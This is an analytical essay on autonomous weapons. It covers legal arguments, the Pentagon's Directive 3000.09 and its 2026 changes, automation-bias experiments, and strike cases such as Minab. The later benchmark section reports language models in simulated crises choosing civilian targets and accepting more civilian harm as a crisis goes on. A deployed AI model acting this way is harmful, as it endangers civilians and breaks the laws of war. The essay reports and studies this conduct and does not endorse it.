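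Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, the Army lawyer who had debated the same questions with Human Rights Watch, argued in *Out of the loop* (2013) that autonomy does not make a weapon unlawful in itself. A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires, or if it is of a kind that causes unnecessary suffering. An autonomous weapon that cannot tell civilians from fighters need not meet any of these conditions, because a commander could send it against tanks in an empty desert or warships far from any shipping lane. Using the same weapon in a town could be a war crime, for which the commander who ordered it would be responsible.

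*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) makes the related complaint that critics misunderstand the rule of distinction and define autonomous weapons too broadly.

However, the argument shows only that existing law does not ban these weapons. States can ban a weapon that has lawful uses. An army could lay antipersonnel mines in a fenced and guarded field without endangering any civilian, but most states banned them because armies so often did not take such care. Whether autonomous weapons deserve the same treatment depends on how armies are likely to use them, not on the distinction between unlawful weapons and unlawful attacks.

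### Developing norms within existing law

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, law professors at American University and Columbia University, expected autonomy to arrive gradually, as engineers automated navigation, then tracking, then the timing of a shot, each for good reasons. An army would therefore never obviously cross from permitted to prohibited weapons. They also doubted that anyone could verify a ban, because a drone that waits for human approval may be physically identical to one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight. Finally, they argued that if machines did become better than soldiers at telling civilians from combatants, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

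They wanted states to adapt the existing law of war to autonomous weapons and to regulate how armies develop, deploy and use them. Under their proposal, the United States would start by setting standards for its own forces, explaining them publicly and encouraging allies to adopt similar ones. Shared expectations could then develop alongside the technology. Anderson and Waxman (2017) discuss the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which defines the terms and sets guidelines for avoiding unintended attacks.

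The difficulty of verification is the hardest objection for supporters of a ban to answer, but it also counts against regulation. An inspector who cannot tell whether a drone waits for human approval also cannot tell whether it stays within a permitted search area. Gradual development has another weakness. Norms that grow out of military practice may end up permitting whatever weapons armies have already bought, which is why Human Rights Watch wanted an early ban.

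### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, on 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed it. As the Federation of American Scientists reported, the directive defined an autonomous weapon in close to the usual way, as one that needs no "further intervention by a human operator" after activation to select and attack its targets. The January 2023 revision drops the word "human", but this changes little because the revision defines an operator as a person.

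The central rule in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that a weapon's design must leave the people who command and operate it able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". To support this, the directive requires:

- realistic testing against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures
- controls that trained operators readily understand, with clear feedback on what the system is doing
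- engagements that stay within the time and area the commander intended, failing which the weapon must stop or ask the operator for more input
- a legal review of each weapon, and training for the people who use it.

Some weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined first by the official in charge of research and then by the one in charge of acquisition. The type of target and the use of the weapon decide whether this senior review applies:

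| Weapon and use | Treatment under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a target, or a particular group of targets, that an operator selected | "Semi-autonomous"; no senior review |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship or staffed base against incoming missiles | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review |
| Supervised weapon that defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels against objects | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review |
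| Supervised gun that defends a base by selecting and firing at people | Senior review |
| Loitering munition that searches for any vehicle of a given model | Senior review |
| Mine | Outside the directive |

A general type of target, such as a model of tank, does not count as a particular group. A manufacturer therefore cannot call the loitering munition semi-autonomous just because an operator "selected" all launchers of a certain shape.

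The word "appropriate" is much less exact. The directive does not define it or require a person to approve each attack, watch it or be able to stop it. Reviewers check that the design allows human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes", so judgment exercised before launch can count. The commander who released a munition over farmland for two hours, with no radio link, could comply if the senior officials had approved such a use. Her munition would stay within the time and area she intended, since she had set both. The reviewers must consider risks to people and objects that are not targets, but the directive sets no numerical limit on how long a weapon may search or how often it may be wrong. It says that minimising failures means reducing them to "acceptable levels", not reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

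By 2023, Michael Horowitz ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy on autonomous weapons. He and Scharre had earlier defined meaningful human control in a way that allowed humans to exercise it in advance. Horowitz told reporters that the revised policy was "not a major policy change" and that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The directive also does not cover early science and technology work, the stage at which Human Rights Watch had wanted reviews to begin. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) acknowledged that the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but judged the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

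### The directive in 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring companies that sell it AI models to accept "any lawful use" of them. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) said that a January memo had "apparently removed" the requirement of appropriate human judgment. This probably overstates what happened, because that summer the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) still described the requirement as established in the directive.

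On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for reliable, controllable systems, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, asking what would reduce the risks if a new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline.

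The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put much of the existing policy into law. Its draft of the annual defence bill, finished in June, would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or terminate its operation, and that the weapon record how it selected targets. On a plain reading, the munition with no radio link would not meet these requirements. Although the draft relies mainly on regulation and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI and autonomy, it would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, where a mistake would be catastrophic.

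Others disagree about what the rules should cover. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls for tighter wording because officials and commentators routinely conflate semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a broader definition that includes software directing many drones at once, if the software can choose targets and order strikes by itself. Otherwise, the directive could cover each drone but not the software that controls them.

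### Speed, jamming and swarms

Armed forces want autonomy for reasons that do not depend on robots being more ethical, the simplest being that human decisions can take too long. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second and first detected 25 kilometres away arrives in 83 seconds, and one flying three times as fast arrives in 28. If 20 missiles come at once and an operator needs ten seconds to consider each, considering them all takes 200 seconds. The crew can supervise a defensive gun as a whole but does not have time to approve every shot.

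Large numbers of cheap drones create the same problem on land. According to CSIS, Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, roughly 170 a day, along with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. Large numbers are also a problem for the attacker, because a typical strike by a single small drone on either side takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander. An army that wants thousands of drones in the air at once will run out of crews unless software takes over some of the work.

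The third reason is that most drones need a continuous link to an operator, which jamming, hills or distance can cut. A drone that can finish its mission alone is still useful when the link fails. CSIS also warns that Russia learns from every engagement, so a country that waits will fall behind. But CSIS says that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", in which the drone plans its route, finds a target and chooses how to strike, although Russia's V2U has come closest.

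These reasons justify different amounts of autonomy. The argument from speed is very strong for defence against missiles and drones, but it is a poor objection to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' treaty proposal, which would probably leave such defences largely alone, as Docherty thought it would leave the Phalanx. Jamming justifies letting a drone complete an attack on a target that a person has already chosen, as the Molniya does. It is a reason to let the drone choose the target only when the target is not known before the link is lost. The shortage of crews is the best military argument for weapons that search by themselves, but it is also the most worrying for civilians, because people would pay less attention to each attack in order to carry out more of them.

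Supporters of a ban can reply that if neither side had such weapons, neither would need them to keep up. This argument holds only if each side trusts the other to comply, and Anderson and Waxman's point about software gives both sides reason to doubt that the other will.

### How much depends on machines that did not exist

Schmitt and Thurnher's argument requires only one lawful use of autonomous weapons, and naval guns that shoot down missiles already provided one in 2012. The argument from speed also rests on existing weapons. Neither argument depends on a machine that can recognise surrender or weigh civilian lives.

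Arkin's argument depends on a forecast that robots will outperform soldiers ethically. His governor was a research prototype, and he told Hyman that he had handed in the project without knowing whether the Pentagon would use it. Routledge, the publisher of his book on the subject, describes the first steps towards such robots as "within reach in the future". Anderson and Waxman's warning that a ban would cost lives relies on the same forecast. Human Rights Watch's prediction that machines would keep failing was no better tested, and how well machines now perform is a separate question. But the uncertainty does not favour both sides equally. The possibility that the machines might turn out well is a reason to continue research and to make any ban reversible, but a poor reason to field a weapon before anyone has shown that it works.

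### Who enforces the rules

Regulation without a ban depends on someone refusing unsafe weapons. In the United States, senior officials of the department that wants to use the weapons make that decision. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the process, so outsiders can seldom check the results or tell whether the review is strict.

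One check is a provision of the 2026 defense act, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, that requires the defense secretary to give notice of waivers of the directive. The Senate draft would add a repository of failures and near misses. It would also make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as expected against a real enemy, though the same year's Pentagon budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

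Suppliers could impose limits of their own, but the "any lawful use" policy is meant to prevent this. Anthropic, an AI company, refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Hegseth directed that the company be designated a "supply chain risk".

Meanwhile the pressure to field more weapons is growing. The budget request for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group rose from $225 million to about $54 billion. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command uniting the military's drone efforts is due to begin operating by October 2027, with a mission to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap uncrewed forces. Reviewers who delay a weapon will therefore delay one of the department's main priorities.

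All this concerns a country that publishes its policy and has a legislature that asks questions. Nothing public shows whether Russia reviewed the V2U, or what any review concluded. A treaty would not fix this by itself, since Russia could refuse to join or cheat, and the law of war has always relied heavily on armies policing themselves. But a treaty would give other governments an agreed rule to cite and, if they negotiated one, a right to information. Defenders of regulation could ask for the same things without a ban: published review standards, accident reports, and records that investigators can examine after a strike. Without them, a foreign government has to trust that another country's weapons are under appropriate human judgment.

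## Does human approval stop a machine's mistakes?

Sharkey rejects weapons whose targets a human merely approves (level 3) or has a short time to veto (level 4), largely because of automation bias, the tendency to let a computer's mistakes through. Psychologists have studied this bias since the 1990s, mostly in simulated cockpits, and distinguish two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong prompt from the computer, as when an operator approves a recommended attack on a lorry full of rakes. An *omission error* is failing to act because the computer gave no prompt, as when no warning appears and the operator never notices that a barracks has become a school.

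### Students and pilots with a fallible aid

Many of the best-known experiments are by the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center. In *Automation*, Skitka describes one with 80 students. Each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge reached its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong prompt for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could have caught every mistake by checking the instruments.

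The average number of correct responses was as follows:

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events on which the aid gave no prompt | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events on which the aid gave a wrong prompt | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students followed about 65% of the wrong prompts. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. When the aid gave no prompt, students who relied on it missed 41% of the events, compared with 3% for students who had no aid. Cummings (2006) wrote in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that the students "almost always" followed incorrect directives, which overstates the 65% rate.

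Despite these errors, the students did better overall with the aid than without it. By a rough calculation from the table, the aid increased the number of correct responses by about 0.13 for each event on which it was right and reduced it by about 0.52 for each event on which it was wrong. If the students had kept trusting it to the same extent, it would have done more harm than good once it was wrong more than about one time in five. This calculation treats all errors as equal, which would be unreasonable for air strikes. If an error that the aid caused counted ten times as much as one that it prevented, the limit would fall to about one in 40.

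Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Almost all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, although they said afterwards that the message alone would not have been enough reason to do so.

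In another study of airline-style cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots explaining their decisions tended to "remember" signs that had not been there. An operator who sincerely tells an inquiry that they checked a target may therefore be mistaken. This is a problem for any army that relies on operators' accounts to show that they deliberated.

### The Tomahawk experiment

Sharkey's experimental evidence against level 3 comes from Mary Cummings's work on the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile the US Navy was designing so that an operator could redirect it in flight. Cummings and Guerlain describe the experiment in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*. They trained 64 engineering students for about an hour and a half and gave them a printed table of missiles and targets. A new target then appeared, and the students had to choose which missile to send to it.

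Each student did this twice, once with recommendations from a computer algorithm and once without. The recommendations were circles beside three missiles, showing the algorithm's rating of how well each suited the target. For half the students, the trial with recommendations also included intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account and that made its first choice wrong.

The students were significantly faster with recommendations. They were less accurate when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024; chance alone would produce such a difference about 2% of the time). But their overall accuracy did not differ significantly with and without recommendations (p = 0.222).

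This evidence supports Sharkey less strongly than his guideline implies. The students given wrong recommendations also had an extra piece of intelligence to consider, so their problem may have been harder. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledged that their test did not establish cause and effect, though they thought it suggested a bias.

The experiment also did not test level 3. The students chose a missile from a ranked list, instead of approving a single proposal, and somebody else had already selected the target. This task is closest to Sharkey's level 2, which he says could be acceptable. If the result shows automation bias, then the bias can occur at level 2 as well.

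### Friendly or enemy aircraft

A much larger experiment tested advice about targets themselves. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. The participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail, parts of which were hidden. Most then received advice, right or wrong at random, from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as having undergone "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained.

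Participants changed their answer after 23% of the recommendations. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for people who knew somewhat more, and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. People who had done well in practice rounds also changed their answers less. Changing an answer is an error only if the advice is wrong, so these rates measure reliance on AI more than bias. Participants were most willing to follow a well-tested human analyst, so an army that replaced the computer with a confident colleague would not necessarily get more independent judgement.

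Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's features themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. The rates were about 8% and 18% after counting only trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, which suggests that they considered its reliability.

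This is the best recent evidence that future officers can resist a computer's mistakes. Training is a plausible reason, but the study cannot show it, because the cadets differed from the civilians in other ways and took the survey three years later. Expertise does not always protect people from a computer's mistakes, since wrong computer suggestions have made radiologists of all experience levels less accurate at reading mammograms.

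The experiment's design also made the advice easier to resist, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw it. At level 3, the operator may see the computer's label before forming any opinion. The experiment could not detect omission errors either, because nobody had a chance to correct a mistake without receiving advice.

### People who distrust algorithms

Some people instead reject a computer's advice even when they have good reason to follow it, a tendency psychologists call *algorithm aversion*. Someone who overrides a correct warning that a building is a school can cause as much harm as someone who accepts a false claim that it is a barracks.

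Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and civilians each rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure probably exaggerates the problem. The cadets' percentage is based on 516 trials, which is about the number of all the easier rounds in which they received AI advice. It therefore seems to include many trials in which a cadet's first answer was already right and there was no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues also note that people may keep their answers because they are confident in themselves, not because they distrust the machine.

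Aversion does not cancel out automation bias. If operators reject some good recommendations and accept some bad ones, the army misses lawful targets and still attacks unlawful ones. Experience can shift the balance between the two. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people made more automation-bias errors with an aid whose accuracy was constantly high than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who has approved 500 correct targets in a row has learned that checking is a waste of time, and may be least prepared for the next one to be wrong.

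### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

Sharkey's example of a failed veto is the Patriot, a US Army missile system that shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. He dates the shoot-downs to 2004, but both took place during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the year Horowitz and Kahn give. The error probably comes from Cummings's 2006 article, which Sharkey cites and which also dates them to 2004.

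Cummings, citing a 2003 report by the US Army's missile-defence command, writes that the displays were confusing and often incorrect, and that poorly trained operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry into the Tornado, however, the Patriot's software classified the aircraft as a missile flying towards the battery, and the crew had about a minute to decide. They received no reply to an electronic request for identification, and they launched. On this account, the crew acted on a wrong classification rather than failing to stop an automatic launch, so the Tornado case fits level 3 better than level 4.

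Either way, having a human present did not prevent the computer's mistake. The case does not show how often crews corrected such mistakes, because the ones they corrected caused no crash and led to no inquiry. It also does not separate automation bias from other causes. If the screen shows a missile and the identification system gets no reply, even a sceptical operator has little reason to doubt the screen, and more time to veto would help only if the crew could get information from elsewhere. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisational habit of leaving the system on its automated settings. Kahn and colleagues' *AI Safety and Automation Bias* likewise treats the Patriot as a lesson about an organisation's policies, and compares it with the US Navy's Aegis, the combat system on the cruiser *Vincennes*.

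The *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing everyone aboard. The computer's data were correct, but the crew believed that the climbing airliner was descending towards the ship. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that the crew rejected a correct identification under extreme stress. Cummings blames the display, which did not show how fast the aircraft's altitude was changing. The crew had to calculate this from successive readings, in their heads or on paper, during a battle.

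These explanations are hard to combine, because people can reject only information they have taken in, and if Cummings is right, the crew never properly received it. The crew did not approve a computer's wrong suggestion in either version, so the *Vincennes* is not an example of automation bias. But the case undermines the assumption that accurate data and a human decision-maker are enough, and it supports Arkin's view that people under stress can be the weaker part of the system.

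### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

Computer programs that recommend targets to staff officers are the largest real test of whether people catch a machine's mistakes, though they are not autonomous weapons. Israeli forces have used several such programs in Gaza. The best known, Gospel and Lavender, search large amounts of intelligence and, by most accounts, recommend targets.

How officers checked the results is much less certain. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli and Palestinian outlet, reported claims by unnamed Israeli intelligence officers that before approving an attack, they had spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mostly checking that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied that Lavender was a list of people to attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

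Kahn and colleagues consider the early reports of a review lasting seconds "likely incorrect", citing a later *Washington Post* investigation. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required before an attack. Without records of individual decisions, outsiders cannot determine how long officers took or how often they refused.

The two accounts imply different remedies. If officers spent 20 seconds checking a person's sex, they could not have found the most important mistake, because a male civilian whom the program took for a fighter would pass that check. More time and better information might have saved lives. But if commanders had decided to accept a high risk of error, an officer who approved a doubtful target was following the rules, and eliminating automation bias would have changed little.

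### The war in Iran and the school at Minab

The United States used AI in targeting on an even larger scale in its 2026 war against Iran. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by a US Air Force officer, reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Palantir's Maven Smart System combined intelligence from many sources to identify and rank targets, and Anthropic's Claude provided another reasoning layer. According to Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Maven supported almost all of the strikes.

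A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that rate does not measure how long people spent reviewing each target, because many people worked at once and planners could have prepared targets long before the war. If 50 teams had shared the first day's targets equally, each team would have had 72 minutes per target. When Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US Central Command, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, he was describing how quickly computers processed information. His remark does not establish how long humans deliberated.

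The speed does reduce the number of people who might notice a mistake. Kahn and colleagues report that, before the war, an Army corps using Maven matched the targeting performance of a unit from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) cites former officials who said that the systems had largely worked as programmed but that the humans behind them may have been unable to keep up.

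On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles struck a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). By September, the United States had not officially accepted responsibility.

Most of what is known about the cause comes from officials who spoke to the news agency Bloomberg about an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. According to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), they blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), gives more details from the American reports. Years earlier, US intelligence had listed the site as a military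 facility. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, and American analysts noticed the change in 2019, but they recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. If this report is accurate, the staff took the absence of a warning as evidence that someone or something had checked the information, an omission error much like those of the students who stopped watching their gauges.

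Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, but the inquiry's findings on AI remain unpublished, so it would be wrong to conclude that an AI decided to bomb a school. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this is an informed opinion, not a finding. Nobody has published what that person saw or how long they had to decide. People also make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials failed to notice that their databases still had its old address. A commander who spent an hour with only the main database would have been no better informed about Minab. Recent photographs or the analysts' note from 2019 would have helped more than extra time.

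*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. The rise may have had other causes, but supporters of the technology cannot cite Somalia as evidence that AI makes strikes safer. After Minab, Central Command tightened its procedures and used more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). This could help if the verification program examines new images, but if it relies on the same outdated database, it will repeat the mistake and make it look confirmed.

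### Training and design that reduce the bias

The most obvious remedies have done poorly in experiments. In a second study, Skitka had 144 students do the simulated flying task, some alone and some in pairs. Adding a second person did not significantly reduce either kind of error, and neither did displaying "Verify" with every prompt or telling students that they must check. The co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to solve, so a colleague with nothing else to do might have helped more. Still, an army should not assume that requiring two people to approve a strike is twice as safe as requiring one.

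Explaining automation bias worked better. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong prompts, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The explanation had no effect on omission errors, the kind that the staff at Central Command seem to have made.

The evidence that accountability reduces errors is mixed. Cummings cites an experiment in which students who had to justify their performance made fewer errors of both kinds. But Mosier and colleagues found no significant difference when they held professional pilots accountable. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Threatening operators with punishment is therefore not a proven way to make them attentive.

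Changes to the screen may be more promising. Cummings and Guerlain describe a study in which pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft did better with correct advice than with none, but worse with wrong advice. The study's researchers recommended displays that present information without telling the pilot what to do, unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Cummings and Guerlain took a similar approach in their next Tomahawk display. The computer excluded missiles that lacked the fuel or the right warhead, a tedious task when up to 128 might be in the air, but no longer ranked the rest.

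For a targeting screen, this would mean showing the video, the age of each image and any conflicting reports, without a box labelled "target". The operator could record a judgement before seeing the computer's assessment, as the West Point cadets did. Nobody has shown that this sequence caused the cadets' low error rate, but it at least makes the operator look at the evidence. Kahn and colleagues add that the most effective designs encourage people to check the computer's output independently, while some explanations of it can increase misplaced trust.

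These remedies take time, and armies use the software to save time. Removing the ranking from the Tomahawk display sacrificed faster decisions, the one clear benefit that Cummings and Guerlain had measured. A commander who wants a thousand strikes a day will be tempted to restore the ranking.

### How strong the case is against approval and veto

The experiments show that human approval stops some of a machine's mistakes, but the share varies widely. Suppose a program proposes 10,000 targets and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. If operators accepted wrong targets as often as Skitka's students followed wrong prompts, they would approve about 130 of the 200. At the cadets' rate, they would approve about 17. Even the lower figure could mean 17 attacks on homes or schools, though neither group is a good model for officers in a war.

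This evidence is enough to reject the claim that a weapon is under meaningful control just because a human approves each attack. It does not establish that level 3 is always unacceptable. None of these experiments compared operators who approve a single target with operators who choose from a list or search for targets themselves, so they cannot show that the danger begins at level 3. The strongest predictors of failure seem to be a lack of independent information and a habit of relying on the aid, and both can occur at any level where a computer influences the choice. In March 2014, Sharkey took the more lenient view that level 3 could be acceptable with adequate time to deliberate. That view fits this evidence better than his outright rejection of level 3, provided that the operator also has information independent of the computer's suggestion.

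Some evidence favours final approval. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment in which a computer located and identified targets while pilots carried out other tasks. Pilots who controlled the weapon's release responded faster on a monitoring task than those whose computer also fired. Making that decision seems to have kept them more alert, but faster responses do not prove that they would have noticed a wrong target.

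The case against level 4 is stronger, although it relies more on reasoning than on experiments. At level 4, unlike level 3, the attack goes ahead if the operator is unsure or inattentive. A veto also requires the vigilance that Skitka's aided students often lacked, because the operator must notice quickly and unprompted that a proposed target is wrong. A ship's crew under missile attack may have no better option than level 4, but the operator of a drone searching farmland usually has one.

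Armed forces could test how well their operators catch a machine's mistakes. Airport security software inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of luggage to see whether screeners notice them. An army could likewise put false targets into realistic exercises, such as a school that an old database lists as a barracks, and count how many its operators approve at wartime speed. That count would be more informative than the number of humans in the loop, and a government that wants others to accept human approval as a safeguard could publish it.

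## Would better machines remove the objection?

A more accurate machine leaves fewer mistakes for a person to catch. But in 2012, Human Rights Watch doubted that machines could ever read people's intentions or judge proportionality, and Noel Sharkey expected AI with general human reasoning ability to remain science fiction for at least 100 years. Other opponents would object even to a perfect machine, because they think letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity.

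### Legal judgment on paper

Sharkey's forecast failed within 14 years, at least for situations that someone has described in words. Large language models, the general-purpose programs behind chatbots, can read an account of an unfamiliar battle, identify the rules that apply and recommend what to do.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, tested nine models on 136 written scenarios based on wars since 1945. They removed the names of countries and places and discarded scenarios that the models seemed to have memorized. More than three-quarters of the scenarios came from civil wars or insurgencies, where it is often unclear who is a fighter. The legal problems included human shields, military targets next to protected buildings, and infrastructure that both soldiers and civilians use.

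Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave a lawful recommendation in 92% of the instances where a legal constraint applied, compared with 88.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and 85% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude's score rose to 94.5% when it reasoned at length before answering. Three small models scored between 31% and 38.5%, and often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects them. The tests took place in January and February 2026, and all three companies have released stronger models since.

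Disproportionate force was the most common violation, as Human Rights Watch might have predicted. It made up 38% of the total, followed by attacks on protected sites at 27% and indiscriminate attacks on civilians at 19%. The stronger models mostly went wrong in borderline cases, such as when they had to weigh several military aims at once, but lawyers and commanders are also most likely to disagree in those cases.

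The 92% figure is less exact than it looks. Three experts in military law wrote the marking checklists, but three of the language models being tested applied them. In a check on 27 scenarios, each of these models disagreed with human experts on two to four. Their error rate was about as large as the 8% of answers they marked as unlawful, although using a majority vote probably reduced the errors. Li and colleagues also compared the models with one another, not with officers, so the scores cannot show whether a model judges better than a soldier.

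Other tests gave worse results. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three older models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, act for countries in 90 multi-turn simulated crises. All three chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on, with the average simulated civilian-casualty value of their attacks rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test of single decisions would miss this drift. Drinkall used ordinary commercial models, and versions adapted for armed forces might behave differently.

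Skill in one area of law may not carry over to another. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on human rights law, a separate body of rules, and their overall scores ranged from only 0.34 to 0.58 out of 1.

### From written scenarios to the battlefield

A written scenario about a frightened mother running after two children with toy guns already identifies the mother, the fear and the toys for the model. A weapon would have to identify them from moving images, perhaps at night and through smoke. Human Rights Watch's claim that machines cannot read intentions is therefore out of date as a claim about reasoning, but these benchmarks do not test whether a machine can perceive what it would need to reason about.

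The recognition software in weapons such as Russia's V2U works on camera images, but a lorry's shape does not reveal whether it is carrying troops. Identifying a fighter without a uniform is harder still. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, explains that under ICRC guidelines a civilian loses protection only if an act is likely to cause enough harm, causes it directly, and is meant to support one side in the conflict against the other. A camera may detect a man firing a rifle, but it cannot show by itself whether he is fighting for the insurgents or defending his shop from looters. Soldiers may attack him as a participant in the war only in the first case.

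A developer could try to combine the two kinds of software, so that one describes the scene and the other applies the law. The combination would then depend on how the legal reasoning copes with incomplete or false descriptions. Li and colleagues tested this by removing sentences from their scenarios or replacing facts with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. The best model's score for the quality of its decisions changed as follows:

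| Information given to Claude Opus 4.6 | Decision quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.84 |
| 20% missing | 0.82 |
| 40% missing | 0.74 |
| 60% missing | 0.52 |
| 40% contradictory | 0.48 |

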